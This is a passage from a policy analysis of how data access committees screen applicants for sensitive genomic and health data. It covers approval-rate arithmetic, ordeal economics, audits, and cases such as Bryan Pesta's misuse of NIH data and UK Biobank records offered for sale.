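One-time vetting also misses changes in people's plans after they pass. The UK limits this risk by continuing to review projects and by keeping the data in accredited environments, but it is making the project reviews less frequent. The panel already accredits whole research programmes and intends to expand this option so that researchers no longer have to apply separately for each hypothesis.

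## What an approval rate can and cannot show about screening

A committee's approval rate depends almost entirely on how it treats honest applicants, because bad-faith applicants, who conceal who they are or what they want the material for, are probably a small share of the total. The committee could refuse all of them or none and still approve nearly the same share of requests, so a high approval rate does not mean that it fails to screen applicants.

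### Two very different committees with the same approval rate

Let *b* be the share of requests that come from bad-faith applicants, *s* the chance that the committee refuses one of them, and *f* the chance that it refuses a good-faith applicant. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

bad-faith share among approved users = *b*(1 − *s*) ÷ approval rate

Suppose 1% of requests are in bad faith and the committee approves 78% of all requests, NIH's rate for genomic data in 2023. Out of every 1,000 requests, 10 are in bad faith and the committee refuses 220. A committee that detects bad faith perfectly refuses all 10, along with 210 of the 990 honest requests (about 21%). A committee that refuses requests at random refuses 22% of each group. It approves about eight bad-faith requests, which make up 1% of its approvals, the same share as among all requests.

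| Bad-faith requests refused (*s*) | Good-faith requests refused (*f*) | Approval rate | Bad-faith approvals per 1,000 requests | Bad-faith share of approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.2% | 78% | 10 | 1.3% |
| 22% | 22.0% | 78% | 7.8 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 78% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 21.2% | 78% | 0 | 0% |

A committee screens only if *s* is higher than *f*, and neither can be calculated from the approval rate. If the committee in the top row rejected every bad-faith applicant and treated honest ones as before, its approval rate would fall by one percentage point, and a new rule about ethics letters could easily change the rate by more than that.

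In the top row, screening does worse than refusing at random, because the bad-faith share is higher among users than among applicants. This could happen if most refusals are for paperwork errors or honest mismatches with the consent terms, since a careful liar can avoid both.

An approval rate puts an upper limit on how many bad-faith applicants a committee can have caught, because the committee cannot catch more applicants than it refuses. If half of all requests were in bad faith, a committee that approved 78% of requests could have caught at most 44% of the bad-faith ones. If only 1% were in bad faith, a committee could have caught all of them at any approval rate up to 99%. The International Cancer Genome Consortium refused none of its first 19 projects, so it caught no bad-faith applicants by refusing them. But if 1% of applicants acted in bad faith, there was an 83% chance that none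 of those 19 did.

Resubmission weakens screening too. If a committee catches half of bad-faith requests in each round and each applicant can try up to three times with the same odds, about 88% of bad-faith applicants will get access. The committee can prevent this only if it recognises the deception and bars the applicant, instead of returning the application with comments.

Approval rates are more informative when they compare groups that differ in risk. Before NIH barred countries of concern in 2024, its committees approved requests from these countries at about the same rate as everyone else's. Yet NIH told GAO that, if it kept reviewing such requests, it would probably reject many of them over doubts that the requesters could meet its terms. HHS OIG's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls* had already reported that NIH did not consider the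 risk posed by foreign investigators when it gave them access. The similar approval rates therefore suggest that the committees gave this risk little weight, although they do not show how many requesters meant harm.

### A court that approved 99.97% of requests

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret US court that reviews the government's requests for intelligence warrants, received 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and denied 11. Many critics concluded that it was a rubber stamp. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argued that they were mistaken because agencies choose which requests to file. Requests take time and losing one is embarrassing, so the government's lawyers have little reason to file a request they expect to lose, and after thousands of cases they know what the judges will accept.

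The court's staff also tell the government what the judge is inclined to decide before the ruling, and the government can then add information, change the request or drop it. According to Lawfare, the court denied none of the 1,588 electronic surveillance requests it received in 2013 and modified 34, or about 2%. But the presiding judge counted substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months of that year. The official count of 34 probably leaves out changes the government made before filing the final version.

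A former chief judge of the court also said in March 2026 that judges often make agencies modify their requests (MLex, 2026). Judges have an interest in defending their court, and a modified request would not necessarily have led to abuse. Still, a quarter of matters changed under review, which makes it unlikely that the court simply signs whatever it receives.

Clarke found similar approval rates in other proceedings where the judge hears only the government. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 requests in one year to search a property without immediately telling the owner. Clarke accepts that these courts might be rubber stamps too. The argument shows only that a careful court and a lax one could both have an approval rate near 100%, so Clarke wants critics to examine what the court approves instead of how often.

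Unlike the court, data access committees deal mostly with researchers who are not expert applicants, and many of these researchers' requests fail. Someone who sets out to deceive a committee has more reason to study its rules and the published statements of approved projects, so honest applicants may be the ones who misjudge what the committee wants.

### Bad-faith applicants who never apply

A regime can also work by deterring bad-faith applicants, which can raise its approval rate. Suppose 1,000 honest researchers and 50 bad-faith applicants request a dataset, and the committee refuses 20% of the honest group and 80% of the others. It approves 810 of the 1,050 requests, or 77%, including ten from bad-faith applicants. If the committee's reputation for catching such applicants then deters 45 of the 50, it approves 801 of 1,005 requests, or 80%, including only one from a bad-faith applicant.

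A data holder could use the deterrence argument to defend almost any regime. A committee may have few refusals and incidents because it scared off every bad-faith applicant or because nobody ever tried to deceive it. A data holder that claims credit for deterrence therefore needs evidence from outside its own approval statistics.

The committee's review may also do little to deter misuse. A researcher who considers misusing data might worry about losing their job or being named in a public report of a breach. Those penalties would deter misuse just as well if the committee approved everyone, as long as it recorded their real identities and someone was likely to discover the misuse. The data holder could then shorten its review and spend the money saved on checking users after approval.

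Screening also deters some honest people from applying. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023) studies hiring in which an employer screens candidates before testing them. Candidates who think their odds are too low don't apply, so screening changes who applies as well as who passes. If the same happens with data, a reputation for strictness could discourage a capable researcher at a little-known college more than a confident impostor. Suppose there are 1,000 honest potential applicants and ten bad-faith ones, and the regime deters 30% of the honest ones but only 10% of the others. The bad-faith share of applicants then rises from 1.0% to 1.3% before the committee reads any applications.

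### Who the paperwork keeps out

Economists have studied when a burden on applicants improves selection. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used "ordeal" to mean a pure burden people must bear to qualify for a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz, writing on the ethics of ordeals, give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as examples.

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a welfare payment and another would gain 10. If the effort of claiming it takes away 11 units, the first person applies because they still gain 89, while the second does not because they would lose one. The payment therefore goes only to the needier person, without the programme examining anyone.

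This works because the intended recipient has more to gain. With sensitive data, the unintended recipient may have more to gain. A doctoral student who could use any of several datasets might gain 10 from a particular one, while a foreign intelligence service might gain 100. The same 11 units of effort would then exclude the student but not the intelligence service.

People apply if the value of access, multiplied by their chance of approval, exceeds the burden of applying, including any penalty they expect later. A burden therefore screens applicants only if it offsets a larger share of the expected gain for those acting in bad faith than for honest ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser similarly concluded that restrictions must burden impostors much more than a programme's intended recipients. Even then, they wrote, some impostors will get through and some intended recipients will lose out.

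*Costly Multidimensional Screening* (2021) repeats a parable from the economist Joseph Stiglitz about an insurance company that moves to the fifth floor of a building with no lift, so that only people with strong hearts apply. Climbing the stairs is wasted effort, but it helps the insurer because it is harder for the people the insurer wants to avoid. A long form doesn't screen out people with bad intentions in this way, since lying on it takes about as much work as telling the truth.

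dbGaP's requirements vary in this respect. NIH's estimate of 45 minutes for the investigator's share of the form is too little to deter anyone determined. Waiting several months might put off someone who needs the data quickly, but it is worse for a postdoctoral fellow on a short contract than for a well-funded organisation that can wait. Security rules may actually favour bad-faith applicants. An honest laboratory without suitable servers has to pay for them, while a dishonest one can promise to comply and spend nothing.

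The seniority rule is a more serious obstacle to outsiders, who would have to spend years earning a suitable post or find a way to fake one. But it does not hinder a professor who already has such a post, whatever that professor intends. Public naming and liability for breaches are probably the best-targeted requirements, because they burden honest users little and matter much more to someone who plans to break the rules, though their effect depends on the chance of getting caught.

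Paperwork and delay are therefore probably a bigger obstacle for poorly resourced researchers than for determined bad-faith applicants. They may still stop people with only a passing interest in misusing the data, and for some datasets those people could pose most of the threat.

There is also a reasonable argument for burdening honest people. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, a government wants to help a low earner but cannot distinguish them from a high earner who works less to look poor. Limiting how much recipients may earn makes the pretence less attractive, so the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 without tempting the high earner to claim it. The low earner dislikes the limit but is better off overall. Likewise, a data holder that could keep impostors out with a burdensome procedure might release more detailed files, and honest researchers might think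 the trade worthwhile. The argument fails if the procedure does not deter impostors, because researchers then bear the burden and the holder still cannot safely release more.

Written applications also partly measure how well someone writes applications. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models applicants who differ in how well they can manipulate an evaluation, a skill that makes it easier for them to qualify without making them a better match. In the model, the resulting waste can approach the whole benefit that applicants get from admission. The model concerns an applicant's quality, not honesty, but a 300-word research use statement has the same problem. The paper proposes admitting people with strong observable qualifications directly and letting those who would otherwise miss out submit a report. For dbGaP, a similar system might let a postdoctoral fellow make a case for access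 instead of excluding them by rank.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could show whether a regime screens by submitting test applications with concealed aims, auditing approved users, and measuring how misuse changes when the rules change.

**Test applications.** A data holder cannot normally calculate *s*, because it does not know which applicants are lying. Researchers who write the applications themselves do know, so they can compare refusal rates directly. Researchers have done this with firms that set up companies for clients. International rules require these firms to check who their customers are, because criminals can hide money behind a company with no traceable owner. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports two rounds of an experiment in which researchers posing as consultants emailed thousands of these firms.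 The researchers randomly varied how risky the customer looked, and refusals barely changed with risk, so *s* was close to *f*.

Refusals rose from 10.5% of approaches in 2010–11 to 14.5% in 2020–21, but the share offering a company with no identity check also rose, from 8.7% to 10%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the change may not be real, but it illustrates how a refusal rate can rise without screening improving. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, ran a similar test on banks and found that the banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike.

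Reviewers of research can do better than this, though not reliably. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress about an undercover test in which GAO investigators sent a fictitious medical study to three ethics boards. One approved it after minor edits and did not check a false claim that public records would have exposed. The other two asked such detailed questions that the investigators withdrew it. Three boards are too few to estimate a rate, and the investigators had picked ones with light initial paperwork. The test also shows how approval statistics can mislead. A count that leaves out withdrawn applications, as the one for US statistical agencies does, could show one approval and no refusals for this study, even though two of the three boards had stopped it.

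A data access committee could run such a test with modest resources. If it refused 50% of deceptive applications and 20% of matched honest ones, about 40 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Each deceptive application would need to contain some sign of the deception that a diligent reviewer could find, because otherwise the committee would have no way to tell it from an honest one. The data holder could tell reviewers that tests will take place without saying when, and withhold the data if the committee approved a test application.

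**Audits of approved users.** Random audits could estimate the share of approved users acting in bad faith, the second quantity in the formula, but many audits would be needed. If 1% of users acted in bad faith, a sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of including even one. Auditors would also have to recognise bad faith in the users they audited.

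NIH does not proactively audit whether users follow its security rules. It learned of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024 from renewal and close-out reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers, according to GAO. These sources are likely to miss anyone who hides a violation well. GAO recommended more active monitoring, and NIH cited that recommendation in its draft policy of December 2025. One NIH programme, All of Us, already runs random audits and keeps the data on a cloud platform that flags suspicious transfers. But federal auditors found weaknesses in the programme's access controls, according to DHInsights' *NIH’s flagship precision medicine program faces cybersecurity gaps, OIG warns* (2025).

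England's health service audits organisations that receive patient data and publishes the results. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* explains that auditors check whether users keep to their agreements, and that a failure to do so does not necessarily break the law or put privacy at risk. In May 2026, NHS England audited an Oxford University department that uses cancer records and found five such failures in four days, including processing data outside the UK without notifying NHS England and not auditing the organisations to which it passed data. The question closest to bad faith was whether the department used the data only for the agreed purposes, and on this the report records the department's own assurance.

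Audits like these find a lot of carelessness but are less suited to finding deception. They also deter little if breaches go unpunished. According to Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022), hundreds of organisations breached their agreements over seven years and none lost access. The health service said it worked with them to fix the problems because cutting off data could harm patients.

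An audit also cannot distinguish a committee that catches bad-faith applicants from one that never receives any, because the approved users would be acting in good faith in both cases. Test applications can reveal the difference, because researchers submit the bad-faith applications themselves. *Introducing Independence to the FISC* (Chin, 2021) proposes the same kind of audit for the surveillance court, with applications reviewed after approval.

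If review prevents misuse, misuse should fall when review becomes stricter and rise when review is relaxed. The evidence on company formation is mixed. Across countries, firms complied more often where the law was stricter, although the strength of the law explained only 17% of the variation. But Findley and colleagues found no clear improvement over a decade in which the rules tightened worldwide.

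Researchers could run a similar comparison if some repositories adopt NIH's new identity checks earlier than others, comparing misuse before and after in each group, but recorded incidents are too rare for this at present. Forty incidents in about six years is roughly seven a year. With an average of seven, there is an 8% chance of three or fewer in any given year even if nothing has changed.

The comparison would also need detection to stay constant. If NIH tightened its review and began auditing users in the same year, recorded incidents could rise while actual misuse fell. The comparison would also have to include misuse by people without approved access, because someone rejected by a stricter committee might steal the data or get them from an approved colleague.

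## What review has caught and what it has missed

Court records show that Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio, obtained genetic and cognitive data on thousands of children from NIH without disclosing his group's main purpose. He and his collaborators used the data to argue that racial gaps in intelligence test scores are partly genetic. Mainstream geneticists reject this work as biased and unscientific. In January 2026, The New York Times reported that NIH had approved Pesta's request for data from a second study of children while it was still investigating his use of data from the first.

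### How Pesta got the data

Pesta met NIH's rules on who could apply. He had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and had been a full professor since 2016. His collaborators lacked these credentials. John Fuerst was a graduate student, and Emil Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker wrote about race and intelligence online. In March 2018 Fuerst told Pesta by email that a project on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence, a topic the group expected NIH to reject. In another email, Kirkegaard suggested using ordinary medical terms to hide what a study was about.

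The data came from a study of about 9,500 young people in Philadelphia, which NIH distributes through dbGaP. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Bryan J. Pesta v. Laura Bloomberg, et al* (2024), Pesta requested them three times in 2018:

- In April, he proposed to study why male and female brains differ in size and shape while general cognitive ability differs very little between the sexes.
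- In July, he proposed to test whether ancestry predicts mental health, given that diagnosis rates vary between ethnic groups.
- In September, he proposed to study how well polygenic scores, which combine the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, work across ethnic groups.

The April request passed every check. It came from a senior academic at a recognised university, described a plausible study, and gave the committee no sign of another purpose. The September request gave the committee more information. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), one part of that form listed "educational attainment / intelligence" as a trait of interest and proposed separate analyses of White and African American participants. Pesta later cited this passage as evidence that he had told NIH about his topic, and said that his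 research focus had changed over time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio disagreed, finding that none of the three requests disclosed his primary topic. It also noted his admission that he had never examined the data for the purposes given in the first two.

Pesta was more open with his own university. Eight days before the September request, he asked it for a paid sabbatical to study why some people "and groups of people" are smarter than others, and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability. The university agreed. He had also published nine papers between 2008 and 2014 on intelligence and race, ancestry or other group differences. Anyone who compared the NIH requests with the sabbatical proposal or these papers would have had good reason to ask questions, but the access procedure did not require that comparison.

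Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Without NIH's permission, Pesta also uploaded genetic data to a server in the Netherlands to predict the participants' skin, hair and eye colour. On 29 August 2019 he applied to renew the July project. A journal that he edited had accepted the group's paper on ancestry and cognitive ability the day before, and published it the day after. Pesta did not report the paper to NIH because he believed that renewals covered only published papers. NIH later ruled that he should have. The annual renewal is NIH's main routine check on what users do with data, and in this case it relied on the user to report evidence against himself.

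Outside researchers who read the paper complained, and on 19 September NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work with the Philadelphia data. NIH then approved several more of his applications. In December Pesta asked to renew the September project, and both the university and NIH agreed. About a year after the stop order, NIH gave him data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 children through brain scans, tests and DNA samples.

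The ABCD approval is harder to excuse than the first, because NIH already knew about the complaints. NIH did not answer The New York Times's question about why it had approved the request. Different committees handle different datasets, so the ABCD reviewers may not have known about the investigation, a problem that better communication would fix. Or they may have known and thought it unfair to refuse someone before the investigation reached a finding. Fixing that would require a rule that suspends access during an investigation.

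In May 2021, 20 months after the first complaints, NIH found that Pesta had done research outside the approved project, shared data with an unapproved service and failed to report the paper. It based the first finding on his own closeout report for the July project, which described research on intelligence instead of mental health. NIH suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had given an investigator. Cleveland State fired him in 2022, and two courts rejected his claim that it had done so because of his conclusions. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends his research as sound. The district court noted that NIH and the university might have been able to stop him sooner.

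The suspension came before Pesta had published anything from the ABCD data, but it did not stop the data from being used. Pesta said he had destroyed his copies, but could not say whether Fuerst had made one from the home computer. When NIH rejected Pesta's appeal in August 2021, it cited Fuerst's refusal to destroy the Philadelphia data. The group has produced at least 16 papers from the children's data, and a book that Fuerst and colleagues published in 2024 mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times. According to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the study's leaders learned of the misuse from a researcher who had seen posts about it on social media.

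### A false affiliation

In 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. The New York Times learned of this from a former NIH official and from Terry Jernigan, the study's co-director, whom NIH had informed. Unlike Pesta, who had used his real name and post but concealed his purpose, this applicant got past the checks on institution and country by concealing who they were.

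The university's signing official should have caught the false affiliation, but there is no public explanation of how the request got through. A real official may have approved the request without checking whether the applicant worked there, or the applicant may have impersonated an official or used someone else's account. Universities would have to fix the first problem, and NIH could fix the second by verifying identities better.

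Penalties are also weaker when applicants lie about who they are. NIH could suspend Pesta, and his university could fire him, because both knew who he was. The New York Times could not identify the 2024 applicant. If NIH could not either, it could not punish the applicant, and the threat of losing a job or a reputation would not have been a deterrent.

### Refusals

Reviewers have also stopped suspicious requests. NIH officials told GAO that a small number of requests from countries of concern had raised doubts about the requests' legitimacy or the applicants' identities. This is the clearest published sign that NIH's reviewers sometimes check more than whether a project fits the consent terms. NIH did not give a count or say whether its suspicions proved correct.

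By May 2025 NIH was also denying or cancelling requests if anyone listed on them lacked a valid institutional email address or identifier, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Using Pitt Email Accounts for NIH Data Requests* (2025). The university told its researchers to use their work addresses in their federal login accounts. Most people who fail this check are probably honest researchers who registered with the wrong address, but the check should also make a false affiliation harder to sustain.

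The Guardian reported in 2024 that UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, had refused access to Kirkegaard and his European colleagues because they were "not bona fide researchers". UK Biobank requires researchers to belong to a recognised research organisation, and it runs background checks on them. The refusal shows that such rules can stop someone without the right credentials. It doesn't show that UK Biobank was better than NIH at recognising the same circle, because Kirkegaard could not have obtained data from NIH in his own name either, and UK Biobank might have approved a tenured professor with a plausible proposal.

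The group said it had accessed sensitive UK health data despite the refusal, according to the Guardian report that The New York Times cites. If that is true, the data most likely came from an approved user or a copy that had already leaked. Similarly, NIH refused Fuerst permission in February 2020 to publish a paper based on the Philadelphia data, but he published it that September.

### UK Biobank data for sale

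On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank by email that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank looked through more than 160 listings that mentioned it. Most offered help with analysis or summary results that anyone could download, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, without names or addresses. One of these listings advertised records on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

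UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) traced the listings to projects that UK Biobank had approved at Chinese hospitals. In one case a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had done the same. The third case remained unexplained in June. These accounts come mainly from the hospitals, and UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify them.

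If the accounts are correct, at least two of the people who took the data had never applied for it. UK Biobank had checked the institutions' research records, screened them against sanctions lists and vetted the registered researchers. Those checks could all have been accurate about the applicants and still failed to protect the data, because they did not cover other people who could get an applicant's password.

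The export also relied on a gap in the technical controls. Since 2024 UK Biobank has required nearly all researchers to work on its online platform, which blocks direct downloads of participants' records. But researchers could still download their results, and nothing checked whether a results file contained individual records. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported them in results files. Its monitoring detected none of the listings, and an independent expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip-off.

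Honest users have exposed far more data by accident. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (March 2026) reported that researchers had sometimes posted participants' records online unintentionally. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. This mostly happens when researchers publish their analysis code, as many journals require, and upload the underlying data with it.

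UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified from its data without their cooperation. Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, accuse it of playing down the exposure and argue that people are often vulnerable to re-identification. Harm from old copies is also hard to rule out. Before 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download data to their own computers, and about 700 whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies.

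UK Biobank banned the individuals and institutions it held responsible for a data leak and closed the platform to all researchers until it could check what they export. It was imposing new safety measures in September, according to Nature's *A data leak shut a top research biobank* (2026).

### What the incident counts include

Official counts of incidents are very low. By July 2018 NIH had recorded 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests, or about 0.1%. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each case in a few lines, and more than half of the cases did not involve misconduct by users.

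Twenty of the 38 were mistakes by NIH or by the institutions that submitted data. One investigator submitted data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing. In other cases, NIH mixed up the limits on two datasets, so that one reserved for non-profit research appeared to be open to companies. Data access committees made four of the mistakes, twice approving a request by accident. Another committee refused a request, but a software fault caused the decision to be recorded as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

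Users were responsible for the other 18. Seven had done research that their approved request did not describe. Others had, for example, emailed unencrypted data or published results too early. NIH suspended 14 of the 18 users for between one and six months. The length of a suspension did not always match the risk to participants. Three users who released findings before an embargo expired got six months, the same as two whose research broke the limits on how the data could be used. NIH says that embargo breaches do not affect the protection of participants.

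None of the summaries mentions a false statement in an application, but they are too brief to rule one out. A summary in the same style could describe Pesta as an approved user who "conducted research that was not stated in the Data Access Request". The seven cases of research not described in the application could all be honest changes of plan, or some could involve deliberate deception.

For the next period, from July 2018 to May 2024, GAO sorted NIH's 40 confirmed violations by type:

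| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on secondary use | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Data still contained identifiers | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

GAO did not regard a missing citation as a breach of data management or security, so 30 of the 40 cases were more serious. NIH imposed penalties such as suspensions or remediation plans in eight of the 40 and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported a violation themselves and corrected it quickly. This leniency makes sense if NIH depends on self-reporting, because harsher treatment would discourage researchers from reporting violations.

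The New York Times counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH data went to the wrong researchers, served an unapproved purpose or became vulnerable to theft. The two official lists together contain 78 incidents, but ten are missing citations and five are embargo incidents, which do not fit the newspaper's description. Removing those leaves exactly 63, so the newspaper may have counted the same cases. If so, its figure does not independently confirm the official ones, and it may leave out the false affiliation in 2024.

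These counts cover only what NIH learned about, mostly from users' reports and whistleblowers. Officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the volume of research. GAO replied that NIH already collects annual reports from users and could make better use of them. NIH accepted GAO's call for closer monitoring.

Undetected breaches could make the true rate much higher than the recorded one. If NIH had learned of only one in twenty breaches by users before July 2018, the 18 it recorded would imply about 360, or 0.9% of approvals. One in twenty is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. Breaches that leave a public trace, such as a paper on the wrong topic, are much more likely to be discovered than private ones. Kirkegaard wrote in an email to Pesta that analyses the group never published would still be useful for testing its beliefs in private.

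As of September 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had identified no security incidents in its genomic research. But its centre for birth defects relied largely on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own breaches, so incidents could have occurred there without being recorded.

### Requests from countries of concern

NIH's approval rates allow a rare comparison between groups that the US government believes pose different risks. In fiscal year 2023, before the April 2024 ban on new requests from countries of concern, the committees approved applicants from these countries, nearly all of whom were in China, about as often as other applicants.

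One explanation for the equal rates is that the committees were fair. They apply the same criteria to everyone, and whether a project fits the participants' consent does not depend on where the applicant works. The record of violations gives this explanation some support. According to GAO, none of the 40 violations up to May 2024 involved countries of concern. If researchers in those countries had committed violations in proportion to their 7% share of requests, the chance of finding none would have been about 5%. But NIH may be less likely to learn of violations in China, and an applicant who fakes an American affiliation would be counted as American.

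Another explanation is that review was weak. NIH had approved earlier requests but predicted that it would reject many of these if it kept reviewing them, which suggests that its committees had not looked closely at whether applicants could meet its terms. But NIH also wanted the ban because reviewing the requests took a lot of work, and because it expected that new national security rules might soon force it to cut off researchers it had just approved. It may have predicted many rejections partly because it wanted to stop reviewing the requests.

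The committees may also have done their job well and faced a risk they could not detect from an application. US intelligence agencies have warned that foreign governments could use Americans' genomic data for surveillance, coercion or military purposes. A scientist in China could apply truthfully for data for a genuine study and keep every promise in the agreement, and the Chinese government could still obtain a copy from the university.

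This last explanation fits the evidence best, although review may also have been weak. The committees mainly asked about consent, so we would expect similar approval rates even if the risks differed greatly. The explanation also shows why NIH replaced individual review with a rule about location. Such a rule is quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge intentions, but it excludes honest researchers along with any dishonest ones, and it works only if NIH knows where applicants are. At first, NIH still let researchers in these countries who already had the data renew their access.

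After the listings on Xianyu, UK Biobank banned particular institutions and suspended its platform for everyone, but did not bar all researchers in China. The bans penalized the institutions that failed to control their accounts, but only after the data had left.

### NIH's defence and later changes

NIH's Lyric Jorgenson told The New York Times that a new portal for the ABCD data requires users to complete training on responsible use and pass a test. Jorgenson also said, without giving details, that NIH had made changes that would prevent another case like the false affiliation.

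The ABCD Study also requires applicants to belong to an approved institution and to have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. They must keep the data on highly secure computers. Michelman (2026) reported in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that the 2025 security rules now cover the study's genomic data.

These changes would probably have done little to stop Pesta. He could have taken the training and passed the test. When NIH approved his ABCD request in 2020, it had not yet found him guilty of anything, so a ban on people with a record of misuse would have stopped him only if it also covered open investigations. The secure computer rule might have made it harder for Fuerst to copy the data if Pesta had obeyed it, but Pesta had told his university that he would use its laptop and then used his own computer.

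NIH's newer identity and email checks are better suited to the 2024 case. An outsider would need to take over a real account or find someone inside the university to help. The UK Biobank thefts show that this is possible, since both people the hospitals identified had used a registered colleague's account.

NIH may also now have less scope to reject research like Pesta's. It discourages research that could stigmatise groups, but early in 2025, according to The New York Times, it removed references to skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of such research in the guidelines for one large genetic database. An applicant who openly proposed to use that database to study race and intelligence might now have a better chance of approval, and less reason to hide the purpose.

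Critics disagree about how far committees should go in judging applicants. Lauren Hammer Breslow and Vanessa Smith, who work in research ethics, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* that repositories should assume bad actors exist. They want NIH to verify who is asking, confirm ethics approval, audit users and limit copying. Derrington, in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, agrees that NIH scrutinised applications too little and relied too much on good faith, but warns that if access depends on whether officials consider a researcher or a question legitimate, decisions become vulnerable to bias and political change. The revised guidelines suggest this concern is realistic. NIH collected comments on its draft access policy until 18 March 2026, according to its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

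Derrington also recommends making researchers work on a central platform and limiting or ending downloads. That would reduce the need to judge researchers' intentions, because a dishonest user would find it harder to pass the data on. UK Biobank already had such a platform when its data appeared for sale, but it had not yet built a system to inspect what researchers took out of it.

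## How long genomic data take to reach a researcher, and what shortens the wait

Genomic data committees often decide within days or weeks, while researchers report waiting for months, and both accounts can be accurate. The committee for GAIN, an early collection of six genome-wide studies, took a median of 14 days to approve a request in 2007 and 8 days in 2011. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (Simpson, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a late-2010 survey of genetic epidemiologists, 80 of whom had obtained data from dbGaP. Thirty of the 80 said their first request took less than three months, and another 30 said three to four months. A typical user therefore waited roughly ten times as long as GAIN's committee took to decide.

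The two figures cover different periods. GAIN's figure covers the time from when the committee received a request to when it approved it. Simpson and colleagues asked how long it took to complete the application and receive the data. That period can include preparing the request, ethics review, sign-off by the researcher's institution, committee review, a contract, and delivery of the data, and the committee controls only its own review.

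The comparison is rough, because GAIN had a single committee that NIH set up to give prompt access, while the 80 researchers could have dealt with any of dbGaP's committees. Only 27% of the society's members completed the survey, and the 80 did not include anyone who gave up before getting data. But inexperience does not seem to explain the long waits, because for the 30 researchers who had applied more than once, the latest request took about as long as the first.

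### Before the committee sees a request

Finding the right dataset can take much longer than filling in the form. The Treehouse Childhood Cancer Initiative at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares gene activity in a sick child's tumour with that in more than 11,000 other tumours, and gets nearly all the comparison data from public repositories. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the team asked a paper's author which of several vaguely named datasets it needed, applied for that one and got permission a few months later. The dataset contained whole genomes instead of the RNA data the team wanted. The RNA data were in another dataset that had been mislabelled, so the team had to apply again.

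A fuller public description would have prevented this without relaxing any control on the data. dbGaP lists a study's samples and many technical details before anyone applies. The European Genome-phenome Archive, where Treehouse found about half of its datasets, usually showed only a title and a short summary.

Ethics review depends heavily on the researcher's institution. Of the 80 dbGaP users in the 2010 survey, 13 needed full ethics board review, 30 needed expedited review, 16 got a waiver or exemption, and 12 worked at institutions that required no approval. Simpson and colleagues found no significant difference between types of institution or between continents, so the variation seems to come from local rules.

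Getting a waiver or approval from an ethics board can take months, according to Edwin Silverman of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, whose comments on dbGaP are among those NIH (2017) collected from researchers and institutions. When a dataset requires an ethics letter, he said, the applicant's board typically decides that research on data without names does not count as human subjects research, and then issues the letter. For such projects, the delay protects participants very little, since the board decides that it has nothing to review.

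Next, the applicant's institution must sign. Two-thirds of the survey's dbGaP users said it was easy to find a signing official, but people at research institutes and in Europe had more trouble. Some applicants got a research administrator to sign, others got a department head, and two went to the president of their university. People who had trouble finding an official were also more likely to find the whole process difficult, but the type of ethics review made no clear difference.

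Even after a researcher finds the right official, getting a signature can take time. Harvard University told NIH in 2017 that only the official named on a request could see it. If that person was away, the researcher had to recall the request and send it to someone else. Each request also needed separate approval from the IT director, which Silverman complained could take a long time. At Santa Cruz, requests went through several levels of internal review, including one by the university's lawyers.

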